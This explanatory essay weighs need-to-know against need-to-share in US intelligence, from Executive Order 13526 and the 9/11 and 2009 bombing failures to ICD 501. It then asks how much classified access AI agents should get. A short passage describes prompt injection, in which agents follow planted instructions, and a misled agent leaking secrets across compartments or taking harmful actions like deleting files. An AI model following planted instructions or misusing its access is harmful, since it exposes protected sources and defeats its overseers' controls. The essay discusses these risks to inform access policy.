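# Need to know, need to share, and how much AI agents should be allowed to see

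## Clearance, need to know and what an AI agent changes

Need to know is the rule that a person with a security clearance may see a classified record only if their work requires it. Need to share is the opposing principle that people who hold information should give it to others who might use it. *Intelligence Information*, a June 2011 briefing from the US Congressional Research Service, calls it a paradox that intelligence has value only when it reaches someone who can use it, yet every additional reader raises the risk that it gets out.

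The United States began sharing information more widely after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later lost very large numbers of records to a few people with legitimate access. AI agents now raise the same choice between sharing information and restricting it. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by searching data, running code and using other software. People who want agents in government argue that agents are useful only if they can see almost everything.

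### Who may see a secret

The basic rules for classifying information are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, publishes the order and oversees the classification system. Under the order, a record is confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies a record must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower of two levels when in real doubt between them.

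To see the record, a person must meet three conditions. First, they must hold a clearance, meaning that an agency has found them eligible based on a background investigation. Second, they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Third, they must have a need to know, which the order defines as a determination that a prospective recipient requires "specific classified information" for a lawful and authorized government function. Someone must therefore decide whether the person needs that particular information, so a top-secret clearance does not give even a general the right to browse.

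That person is usually whoever holds the record. A government booklet on the nondisclosure agreement, reposted by the document archive The Black Vault, makes the holder responsible for confirming the identity, clearance and need to know of anyone who asks for it.

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency wants a CIA report on a foreign missile program. The analyst has a top-secret clearance and works on missiles, so the ordinary conditions are easy to meet. But the report may also be in a compartment, a set of classified information that requires separate approval beyond a clearance. One formal kind of compartment is the special access program. Only a few cabinet-level officials and their deputies may create one, and they are supposed to do so only when a law requires it or when the information faces an exceptional threat and the normal rules would not protect it. They must keep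 the number of people with access reasonably small.

If the analyst gets the report and a colleague at the State Department then asks for it, the 2009 order lets the analyst's agency pass it on without asking the CIA. The colleague must meet the same three conditions, and the CIA must not have marked the report as needing its prior consent. Originator control is the power of the agency that produced a record to control where it goes next. For records created since the order took effect, it applies only where the originator has marked them, though people often take it for the general rule. As well as restricting access, the order tells agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify.

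Separate computer networks enforce the levels. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, uses NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for records up to secret, and JWICS for top-secret intelligence. Much of the operational work happens on SIPRNet. *Pentagon's secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen* (Demarest, 2022) quotes a senior official of the agency that runs it as saying that the "fight" takes place there. Cloud services for the military have a corresponding "impact level". According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Level 6 holds information up to secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data. Networks sort users by clearance but do much less to sort them by need, so a person with an account can often open any file that has no further access restriction.

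### Least privilege

Computer security has its own version of the rule, which Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), they proposed that every program and every user should run with the smallest set of permissions needed for the job, and gave the military's need to know as an example. A program that prints paychecks has to read the salary file but not change it, so giving it read-only access prevents a mistake in the program from altering the salaries. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs have the permission that was misused.

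Both rules deny access by default and grant it only when a task requires it. Under need to know, one person judges whether another should see particular information, and the threat of punishment backs that judgment. Under least privilege, an administrator chooses the settings in advance, usually for a whole folder or database, and the machine applies them regardless of why anyone wants the file. Saltzer and Schroeder were worried mainly about accident and error, whereas clearance investigators look for disloyalty. In practice the two rules often give different results. For example, a clerk's account can open thousands of records that the clerk has no need to know.

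Two more terms in their glossary suit AI agents rather well. Confinement means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring it cannot release the data. A prescript is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

### Withholding and exposure

Any access rule can fail by withholding a record from someone who needs it, or by exposing a record to someone who doesn't need it and who then loses, sells or publishes it. Making the rule stricter reduces exposure but increases withholding, and loosening it does the reverse. Reducing both requires better judgment about who needs which records.

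Exposure of secrets tends to get noticed, although a competent spy may go undetected for years. When a cable appears in a newspaper, investigators work out who copied it and officials assess the damage. Withholding information leaves hardly any trace. An analyst who never saw a record does not know it exists, so they write the best assessment they can from the available files and have no reason to complain. The official who refused the record, or never thought of sending it, hears nothing more about it. People usually discover what was missing only after a disaster, when an inquiry can compare several agencies' files, as the 9/11 Commission did after the 2001 attacks.

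Incentives also favor withholding. The 2009 order's list of acts that can bring sanctions begins with disclosure to an unauthorized person, followed by improper classification. It does not separately list failing to pass a record to a colleague who needed it, although a catch-all clause covers breaches of the order's other provisions. An official who is unsure whether to share therefore has a good personal reason to refuse. Some motives are less innocent. The Congressional Research Service reported that, according to some observers of bureaucracy, agencies sometimes hold back information because it gives them leverage in a policy decision.

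### What an AI agent changes

The order's conditions for access apply to a "person", and a program cannot sign a nondisclosure agreement or fear prosecution. An agent fits more naturally under the order's definition of an automated information system, which covers hardware or software that collects, processes or stores information. Agencies must ensure that such systems prevent access by unauthorized people. On that reading, the agent needs no clearance, and only the human who reads its output must qualify. But an agent may draw on five hundred records to write one paragraph, when the human who asked for it may have a need to know for only ten of them.

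The most obvious difference is how much an agent can read. An officer with access to a million records will open a few hundred, and that limit helped protect the rest. An agent can work through the entire collection to answer one request, so a careless grant of access that once exposed a few files can now expose all of them. Refusing access also has a bigger downside than before, because the agent might have found connections that no human had time to look for.

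An agent also often cannot say in advance which records it needs. If it is asked which foreign firms supply parts for a missile, it runs a search and uses the results to choose the next one. Human analysts have the same problem. The WMD Commission, which examined US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, argued that on a network the providers of information "cannot know for sure when a user 'needs' a particular piece". In the passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the commission proposed giving users everything broadly available on the network within their clearance, subject to privacy rules. Doing the same for agents would remove the need-to-know judgment about specific information altogether. The alternative is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a prescript, where the agent stops at each restricted record and a person decides whether to allow access. That seems workable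 for ten requests a day, but with ten thousand the person would probably start approving them without reading them.

Agents act as well as read, and need to know does little to limit their actions. "Access" in the 2009 order means the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. An agent that deletes a file or changes a firewall setting can do serious harm without learning anything secret. Least privilege does cover such actions, because it treats permission to read and permission to write as separate grants. The US Army already faces this issue. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a task force at Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. Such teams defend military networks, and some of the agents would fill the posts of network analysts.

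The last difference is that what an agent reads can mislead it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and agents in experiments have followed them. Background investigations don't test for this weakness, and least privilege only limits the damage, since a misled agent misuses permissions it properly holds. Confinement helps more, and classified networks already provide some of it, because an agent on SIPRNet has no direct route to the public internet. Within the network, though, the agent could still put a secret from one compartment into a summary for a reader who isn't approved to see it.

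### AI models on classified networks in late 2026

Frontier models, the most capable ones available, are already on these networks, and Anthropic's Claude was the first. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the company met the Pentagon's requirements in late 2024, and Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be in use there until early 2026. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons.

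The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic, which wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply chain risk, and began a six-month phase-out. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards on them and keeps its own cleared staff involved. An addition of March 2 excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they reach a new agreement. A supplier thus has some say over which parts of government may use a model on secrets, which the 2009 order did not provide for.

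On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It covers both Level 6 and Level 7 and links the deals to the AI strategy the Pentagon issued in January. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that by September about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including all of the work on Maven, the military's Palantir-built intelligence and targeting system. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) also records Michael's view that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael is not a neutral source,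 because he had led the negotiations that broke down.

It is harder to establish how many of these systems are agents, even on the unclassified side. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The versions of ChatGPT and Grok that it added in August are approved only for Level 5, which is for controlled unclassified information (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). The War Department counted "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the platform within five months. But an official who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September complained that they could not build agents there or have the platform work inside an email inbox. Perhaps most of the agents in the official count are saved instructions for a chatbot, with little access to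 anything. The same official claimed that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This is one person's estimate, but it shows an effect of withholding that is unusually easy to see, because users can count the hours they lose.

### What to ask of each case

In every dispute over access, from the September 11 failures to the agents of 2026, it matters who could widen access: the agency that wrote the record, the office that ran the network, a cabinet secretary, or a clerk with a password. It also matters who was harmed, because the people who decide seldom are. Their decision may harm an informant, an allied government or the passengers on an airliner, who never heard about it.

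The removal of Claude gives a rough idea of how hard it is to undo the adoption of AI software. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, while Kahn expected the security reviews and the rebuilding around it to be slow. About six months after the phase-out began, a tenth of the work still had to be moved. A leak of records is harder to undo, because even though a leaked record does not automatically lose its classification under the 2009 order, people who already have a copy still have it.

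## The September 11 failures and the turn to sharing

Al Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. US intelligence agencies had known about two of the nineteen hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, for about twenty months. The 9/11 Commission, an independent inquiry set up in 2002, published its report in July 2004. Its account remains the best evidence that strict need-to-know rules can lead to deaths, although the details support that conclusion less clearly than people often assume.

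### Mihdhar and Hazmi

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, analyzed messages associated with three men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials guessed correctly that two of them might belong to an "operational cadre". The NSA did not try to identify the men, because it saw its job as supporting agencies such as the CIA and waited for one of them to ask, but none did. According to the 9/11 Commission, a check of the NSA's own database would have shown that Nawaf might be Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid al Mihdhar. With that name, the State Department could have found that it had given Hazmi and Mihdhar US visas in Jeddah at almost the same time.

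The CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and learned that he had a US visa. It did not put him on the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists or tell the FBI. The CIA lost track of him in Bangkok, and on January 15 he and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. A cable reporting Hazmi's flight reached the CIA's bin Laden unit in March. Several people opened it but nobody acted, partly because the officer who had handled the case had moved to other work.

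In October 2000 al Qaeda bombed the Navy destroyer USS Cole in Yemen, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation. The following January, an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI identified Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This placed Mihdhar with a known terrorist leader. The FBI agent working with the informant did not speak his languages, and the agent's CIA colleague usually had no time to translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI could not see. The 9/11 Commission found goodwill on both sides and thought the CIA officer might not have understood why the identification mattered.

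In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "John", went back to the old cables, which showed Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. John concluded that something bad was coming, but he was thinking about Southeast Asia. He did not check whether either man was in the United States or raise the possibility with his FBI counterpart.

On June 11 an FBI analyst, "Jane", took three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to the New York agents working on the Cole case. The agents asked why anyone had been following the men. Jane knew only what she had read in NSA reports, and she did not tell them because the reports carried a caveat, a handling instruction that barred her from sharing the contents with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office. A CIA analyst, "Dave", was also in the room and knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight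 and the identification of Khallad, but nobody asked him and he did not volunteer the information. He later said he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information, while Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. On June 13 Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

John asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. She started on July 24, found the cable about Hazmi's flight on August 21 and saw at once what it meant. Hazmi and Mihdhar were on the watchlist by August 24. Jane then asked the FBI's New York office to look for Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. When one of the Cole agents asked for more information, she told him that as a criminal investigator he could not take part and had to destroy his copy of the request.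 He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The search for Mihdhar went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. That agent sent a request for help to Los Angeles on September 11.

The 9/11 Commission believed that the FBI could have held both men for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the Cole case, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. But in its chapter on management, the Commission judged that watchlisting them in 2000, the first missed chance, would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda coped when other operatives failed to get into the country.

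### The Phoenix memo and Moussaoui

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent a memo to headquarters and two colleagues in New York, warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He proposed compiling a list of the schools, contacting them, discussing the theory with other intelligence agencies and seeking visa information on applicants. Managers of two headquarters units were among the addressees but did not see the memo until after the attacks. The 9/11 Commission doubted that acting on it would have uncovered the plot, because the agent was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft. But acting on it might have made the FBI take its next case more seriously.

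That case concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating him on August 15, and the agent in charge soon suspected a hijacking. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his visa. The Minneapolis office wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters thought the evidence too thin for an ordinary criminal warrant. The office therefore sought a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, which required it to connect Moussaoui to a foreign power. French officials supplied a link to a Chechen rebel leader, but headquarters decided this was not enough.

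An FBI supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. The agent there replied that this was not going to happen. Headquarters also refused to let the Minneapolis office give its full report to the aviation authorities. On September 4, headquarters sent several agencies a summary that left out the case agent's view that Moussaoui planned to hijack an airplane. CIA director George Tenet was briefed on the case on August 23, but the FBI's acting director learned of the arrest only on September 11. Soon afterwards, a captured terrorist who was already cooperating with investigators recognized Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps. The 9/11 Commission concluded that his answer would have broken the deadlock over the warrant if anyone had asked him in August.

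Another clue never left the CIA. In the spring the agency had reports of a man called "Mukhtar" who seemed to be planning terrorist activities. In June it learned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. A cable of August 28 gave Mohammed's nickname as Mukhtar, but nobody connected it to the earlier reports.

The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed operational opportunities. In five, officials did not pass information to another agency or did not make sure it arrived. In one, they had no plan for tracking Mihdhar across borders. In the other four, they had the information but did not recognize or connect it.

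### The wall

FBI agents called the separation between intelligence and criminal investigations "the wall." It arose because prosecutors could have used warrants under the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which do not require evidence of a crime, to get around the ordinary rules on searches. Courts therefore read the law as allowing such a warrant only if its "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence. Prosecutors could be told the results of the surveillance but could not direct it.

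In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that required the FBI to share relevant intelligence with prosecutors and regulated how it should do so. According to the 9/11 Commission, officials misunderstood and misapplied them almost immediately. The Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took warrant requests to the special FISA court, made itself the gatekeeper for information going to prosecutors, a role the procedures did not give it. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe that they could not share FISA material with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that they could not share any intelligence with them.

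Barbara Grewe, a lawyer on the inquiry's staff, traced the origin of the NSA's caveats in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (2004). In December 1999 Reno approved surveillance of three people overseas on condition that any resulting reports carry a restriction on sharing. The NSA found it too complicated to work out which reports this covered, so it put the caveat on everything related to bin Laden. The reports on Mihdhar did not fall under Reno's order. Jane could have asked for permission to share them before the June meeting. She asked in late August and received permission, but still told the Cole agent to destroy his copy.

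Grewe was answering Reno's successor, John Ashcroft, who told the inquiry in April 2004 that the wall was the "single greatest structural cause" of September 11 and blamed the 1995 rules. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wall of Separation* (2004) excerpts his testimony. Grewe showed that the rules covered what the FBI gathered in its own intelligence investigations and passed to prosecutors, but not NSA or CIA reports or sharing between two FBI agents. The government kept the monograph secret until June 2009, when Secrecy News (2009) reported its release. The Federation of American Scientists, which publishes that newsletter, quotes the monograph's conclusion that "there was no legal reason why the information could not have been shared".

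That finding is about Mihdhar and Hazmi, but some of the wall's restrictions were real. In 2000, after discovering many errors in the FBI's applications, the FISA court ordered that nothing from its bin Laden warrants go to criminal investigators or prosecutors without its permission. Everyone who saw the material had to sign a form acknowledging the restrictions, and agents began to fear for their jobs. Reno twice turned down reforms because her officials could not agree on them. Congress loosened the law in October 2001 by requiring only that intelligence be a "significant purpose" of a warrant. The court still rejected some of the Justice Department's new rules, and the department had to win the first appeal in the court's history.

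So the barrier was partly law and partly habit, and the habit was stricter than the law. The court, the Justice Department, the NSA and the FBI each added some caution, and as a result the rule applied in a New York squad room prohibited things that nobody had decided to prohibit.

### Two arguments against need to know

In *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information*, the part of its report on remedies, the 9/11 Commission called resistance to sharing the biggest impediment to analysis that draws on all sources. It blamed incentives that penalized officials for sharing too much but not for withholding. The Commission traced this to the Cold War assumptions that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information and that the danger of a leak outweighs the benefit of sharing it more widely. It also criticized overclassification. It recommended replacing "need to know" with "need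 to share" and rewarding people for sharing.

The 9/11 Commission also proposed a practical design for sharing. Agencies would separate what a report says from how they obtained it, so that as many people as possible could read some version. Each agency would keep its own database, but users elsewhere could search it. A user who wanted more detail would send a further query, which the network would grant or refuse under its rules. Every query would leave an audit trail. The design came largely from a task force at the Markle Foundation, a private charity. The commission wanted the president to lead the effort to build it because the policy questions were harder than the technical ones.

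Better incentives would have helped with Dave, who thought that answering questions was not his job. They would have done less for the CIA officer in January 2001, who apparently did not realize what he had. *Information Sharing* (2005), a chapter of the WMD Commission's report, objects to strict need to know because providers on a network cannot tell who needs a record. This objection fits the second problem better because it applies even when everyone means well. For example, the value of Hazmi's surname depended on a State Department visa file that an NSA analyst had no reason to know existed.

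The WMD Commission later rejected the word "sharing" because it implies that the agency that collected the information owns it. The commission argued that officials hold information in trust for the nation, and that agencies should have to submit all intelligence to a common system. Anyone who wanted to keep something out should have to prove that doing so served the national interest. The collecting agency should not make that decision, because it tends to undervalue sharing. For example, early doubts about Curveball, an informant whose false claims about biological weapons went into US assessments of Iraq, had not circulated widely among analysts.

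The WMD Commission also saw the danger of sharing too much, warning that even an accidental disclosure could lead to "dead agents". It wanted strong identity checks, encryption, audits to check why a person had opened a report, and perhaps terminals that could not copy data to a disc. Extremely sensitive material would remain restricted to named readers. Other users would see an entry for it in something like a library catalog, with a contact who could decide quickly whether to grant access. The commission acknowledged that some catalog entries would themselves reveal too much.

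Neither remedy fully addresses what happened in 1999. The NSA's information on Hazmi was already available on request, but no one asked for it. A searchable network makes asking easier, but a person still has to think of the question.

### The 2004 reform act

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies and gave the director "principal authority to ensure maximum availability" of intelligence among them, consistent with national security. It also required the director to set common security and technical standards. These provisions are now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*.

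The same section orders the director to protect intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure. Congress knew this duty would clash with the duty to share, and told the director to "establish policies and procedures to resolve conflicts" between the two, but did not say how. Agencies are to remove information about sources from reports so that the reports can circulate at the lowest possible classification, much as the 9/11 Commission had proposed. The director may delegate the duty to protect sources only to the principal deputy. Under the U.S. Code, one office is therefore accountable for failures of both sharing and protection, whereas before 2004 the people who argued for sharing and those who argued for security had usually reported to different bosses.

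The act also wrote the new National Counterterrorism Center into law as the place where analysts would combine intelligence on terrorism from every agency. It required the president to create an Information Sharing Environment, a set of common policies and technology for sharing terrorism information among federal agencies, states, local governments, tribes and private companies. A program manager would plan and monitor it.

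The WMD Commission thought this last arrangement unworkable. The program manager had a two-year term, an advisory role and no budget authority over sharing programs, so disputes the manager could not settle would go to the White House budget office. The mandate covered only terrorism, although analysts looking for terrorists need to search everything else too. A member of the council that advised on the project described the project's first product as a "plan to make a plan". Six years later the job was still mostly coordination. Kshemendra Paul, then the program manager, compared his office to people who set highway standards, and told Congress in testimony quoted by the Congressional Research Service that "we are not pouring the concrete". The more important step inside the intelligence agencies was a later order from the director, Intelligence Community Directive 501, which created a responsibility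 to provide information.

### The airliner plot of Christmas 2009

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Flight 253 as it approached Detroit, but the bomb in his underwear failed to detonate. On November 18, his father had told US embassy officials in Abuja that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Over the same weeks, US intelligence was watching for attacks by al Qaeda's branch in Yemen, according to the Christian Science Monitor article *John Brennan*. Nobody connected the father's warning to that threat, and Abdulmutallab kept his visa and stayed off the No Fly List.

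By then the reforms had been in place for five years. A preliminary White House (2010) review of the attempted bombing, released on January 7, listed a failure of analysis first, because counterterrorism staff had not managed to "identify, correlate, and fuse" the separate clues. ABC News' *Obama Releases Security Review of Attempted Bombing* quotes a passage saying that the information had been available to analysts at both the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, so the problem looked more like a failure to connect the clues than a lack of sharing. The clues were in several data systems, and Nextgov's *Analysis, not info sharing, blamed for intell failure* (2010) reported that officials had not searched all of them.

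Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had chaired the 9/11 Commission, agreed. ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010) records their testimony to a Senate committee that month, in which they called strengthening analysis the greatest challenge to come out of the plot. Five and a half years earlier, they had signed a report that identified resistance to sharing as the main obstacle.

Congress was less sure that sharing had worked. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Dianne Feinstein and Kit Bond, said after a closed hearing that some CIA material and intercepted communications "never reached the proper places". In May the committee published its *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), which identified fourteen points of failure. Fox News' *A look at the points of error that resulted in attempted bombing* lists several. Relevant intelligence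 did not reach everyone at the CIA who should have had it, and the agency sent out some key reporting only after the attack. One CIA division did not search databases that held reports on Abdulmutallab, and a counterterrorism office searched too narrowly for his name. Emptywheel's *Nine Years After 9/11, Intelligence Community Still Missing Threats to Us* (2010) reprints another point, that analysts were concentrating on threats to Americans in Yemen and paying less attention to the United States itself, a mistake much like the one John had made about Malaysia in 2001.

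These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a report sits in a database that an analyst can search, but the analyst never sees it, officials can disagree about whether it was shared. Overall, the reviews suggest that sharing had improved since 2001 but was still incomplete, and that the clues that did get through were not enough to make anyone act.

### Access or attention

One conclusion from 2009 is that lack of access was no longer the main obstacle. Analysts could already open more than they could read, and access to more databases would have given them still more to read. The 9/11 Commission had made a similar point in its chapter on management, which treated the sharing failures as symptoms of a deeper problem. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient with no attending physician, and it sympathized with junior officers "drowning in information".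 On this view, the remedy is to give someone responsibility for each case and the time to pursue it, while wider access, for people or for machines, would increase the risk of exposure and bring little benefit.

The same facts can support the opposite policy. If people cannot read everything they are allowed to open, perhaps a machine should read it for them. Government Executive's *Senate probe finds 14 failures in Christmas bomb attempt* (2010) reported that the Senate committee called for advanced information technology to detect threats, a small step in this direction. An ordinary search tool still needs someone to type a name. An AI agent could run thousands of searches that no analyst had thought of, including the one that nobody asked the NSA for in 1999. But to find what people had missed, it would need far more access than most human analysts have, including the internal CIA reports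 that the FBI could not see in 2001 and the reporting that the CIA had not yet sent out in 2009.

The choice between these policies depends on whether the hard part was finding the connection or getting someone to act on it. Some of the 2001 evidence suggests that software would have helped. Mary needed four weeks of spare time to find three cables, and software can easily match "Mukhtar" in one report to "Mukhtar" in another. But in the Moussaoui case, Minneapolis had the right theory in August and headquarters did not believe it, so headquarters might not have believed a computer's warning either. Officials also had a direct warning about Abdulmutallab from his father, who went to an embassy to tell them his concerns.

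False alarms make an agent's task harder than it looks in hindsight. The inquiries started with the attackers' names and worked backwards, but an agent in December 2009 would have had to pick out Abdulmutallab before he attacked. It is hard to know how many other people in the same databases would have looked equally alarming. An agent that obeyed its access rules would also have stopped at the caveat on the NSA's reports, as Jane did in New York. To prevent that, someone at the NSA would have had to separate the reports that needed the caveat from those that did not, which the agency had decided in 1999 was too much work.

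## Intelligence Community Directive 501 and the responsibility to provide

The 2004 reform act left it to the Director of National Intelligence to resolve conflicts between sharing intelligence and protecting its sources. The main policy for doing this is Intelligence Community Directive 501, which Director Mike McConnell signed on January 21, 2009, shortly before he left the post. It governs how staff at one intelligence agency find and obtain another agency's records. Over the next two years, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) added guidance on hiding records from searches, settling disputes, using records after release and automating access.

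ODNI's *Information Sharing and Audit Data* describes intelligence as a national asset and the agencies as its stewards, with a "responsibility to provide" it. That phrase had already appeared in the title of a 2007 policy memorandum listed by the Federation of American Scientists. Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009) reported that each agency also had to appoint senior officials as stewards, who decide who gets the intelligence that the agency has collected or written.

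Analysts also have a duty to look for information held by other agencies that might help with their assigned work, and to request it when they find it. In 1999 the NSA could have worked out Nawaf al Hazmi's surname but waited for another agency to ask. Under the directive, the NSA would have had to make its reports findable, and CIA analysts would have had to search for them. The duty to search is hard to enforce, though, because an analyst who never searches leaves no record of a refused request.

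### Discovery and retrieval

Discovering a record means learning that it exists, and retrieving it means getting its content. A search might show an analyst a report's subject and date without giving access to the report itself, much like the library catalog that the WMD Commission had proposed for the most sensitive material. Stewards are supposed to make as much as possible available for automatic retrieval, so that analysts can usually open a report as soon as they find it. If a report isn't available that way, the analyst has to request it.

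Only "authorized" personnel have these rights. According to Nextgov, agency heads would choose which employees qualified until a computer system could make that decision using facts about each person.

An agency can seek an exemption from discovery, which keeps a record out of other agencies' searches, if revealing the record could compromise sources, methods or activities. Under the guidance that followed in May 2009, an agency head recommends an exemption and the Director of National Intelligence grants it, although Nextgov described this as a decision for senior agency officials. The guidance therefore prevents an agency from hiding a record on its own authority, but the agency can still refuse to show other agencies the content, at least at first.

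### A refused request, step by step

ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) keeps need to know but puts most of the burden of justification on the steward. The person requesting a record must explain their role and their mission need, meaning what they need the record for in their assigned work. The steward must accept this as satisfying need to know, "absent specific information to the contrary". To refuse, the steward must put in writing "specific, articulable facts" showing that the risk of giving the record to this person significantly outweighs the need. The only other ground for refusal is that sharing would break a law, a court order or guidelines approved by the Attorney General.

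A Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analyst who works on a foreign missile program might find an entry for a CIA report on a company that sells guidance parts, but be unable to open the report. The analyst would then write to the CIA's steward and copy the Sensitive Review Boards at both agencies. Each board consists of a few officials near the top of the civil service pay scale or above it, who are cleared for everything, including compartments, so that they can judge such disputes.

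The steward has ten business days to refuse. The steward might do so if the report comes from one informant inside the company and its details could identify him. The refusal and the reasons go to the two boards. The DIA's board then tells the analyst the decision, and the reasons "as appropriate", so the analyst may never learn exactly why the CIA refused.

Within five business days of receiving the refusal, the DIA's board must consult the analyst and decide whether to contest it. The analyst cannot use this procedure to appeal without the board. If the board contests the refusal, the two boards have seven business days to agree. They might settle on a version of the report that omits the details pointing to the informant. If they cannot agree, they have three more days to send the case to a Senior Review Group at ODNI, which has 15 days to check that the file is complete and pass it to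 the Director of National Intelligence. The director makes the final decision in writing and has no deadline.

A dispute can take up to 40 business days to reach the director. If it depends on a legal restriction, such as the rules on Americans' communications collected under FISA, the boards get ten extra days to consult lawyers. If the agencies and the director cannot resolve such a case, the director must refer it to the Attorney General.

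Eight weeks may be acceptable for a study of missile parts but is much too long for a warning. In 2001, the FBI analyst "Mary" found the cable about Hazmi's flight on August 21, 14 business days before the attacks. If she had filed a request that day and the steward had taken the full ten days to refuse it, her own agency's board could still have been deciding on September 11 whether to object. Analysts can ask for faster treatment, for example to save lives, but the boards and the director then have to make "every effort" and have no fixed deadline.

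Board members can also see records that are exempt from discovery, unless the director restricts their access, and they must make sure that colleagues get what is relevant to their work. A board member can therefore request a record for an analyst who has no way of knowing that it exists. This partly makes up for the exemptions, but it depends on a few senior people noticing what matters to everyone else in their agency.

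ODNI's *Subsequent Use of Information* (2010) sets rules for how the analyst uses the report after receiving it. The analyst may use it only for their own mission need, must check its quality and reliability as well as they can, and must cite it precisely enough for others to identify the original. The CIA's steward must help with questions about the report, which should make it easier to uncover doubts like those about Curveball, the informant on Iraqi weapons. The DIA, as the receiving agency, bears the risks of using the report, so the CIA can point to that rule if the DIA relies on the report and it is wrong.

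### Automating the decision

Written requests are too slow for everyday use. ODNI's *Attribute-Based Authorization and Access Management* (2010) therefore required agencies to control access with attributes, which are facts about a user or a record that a computer can check. A user's attributes might include a clearance level, a list of approved compartments and an assigned subject, and a record would carry matching labels. When an analyst tries to open a report, the computer checks the analyst's attributes and the report's labels against a rule, such as "top secret, approved for this compartment and assigned to missile work", and grants or refuses access. If the analyst moves to another job, changing one attribute removes access to the missile files and grants access to different ones. The method fails if the attributes are out of date, so the guidance requires agencies to keep them accurate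 and draw them from authoritative sources.

Access based on attributes is closer to need to know than ordinary folder permissions are, because it can follow a person's work. But a computer can test only what someone has recorded. "Assigned to missile work" is a rough substitute for needing a particular report, and no attribute can show whether the danger to one informant outweighs one analyst's need. Attributes also work poorly when nobody expected the connection. In 1999, the State Department's visa file on Hazmi would probably not have been labeled "terrorism", so a rule that gave counterterrorism analysts everything with that label would not have given them the file.

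ODNI's specification *Fine Access Control* applies the same idea at the level of "a specific piece of data". In principle, a system could then show the analyst three paragraphs of the CIA report and withhold the fourth, which describes the informant, but someone would first have to label the paragraphs separately.

### Evidence on how the directive worked

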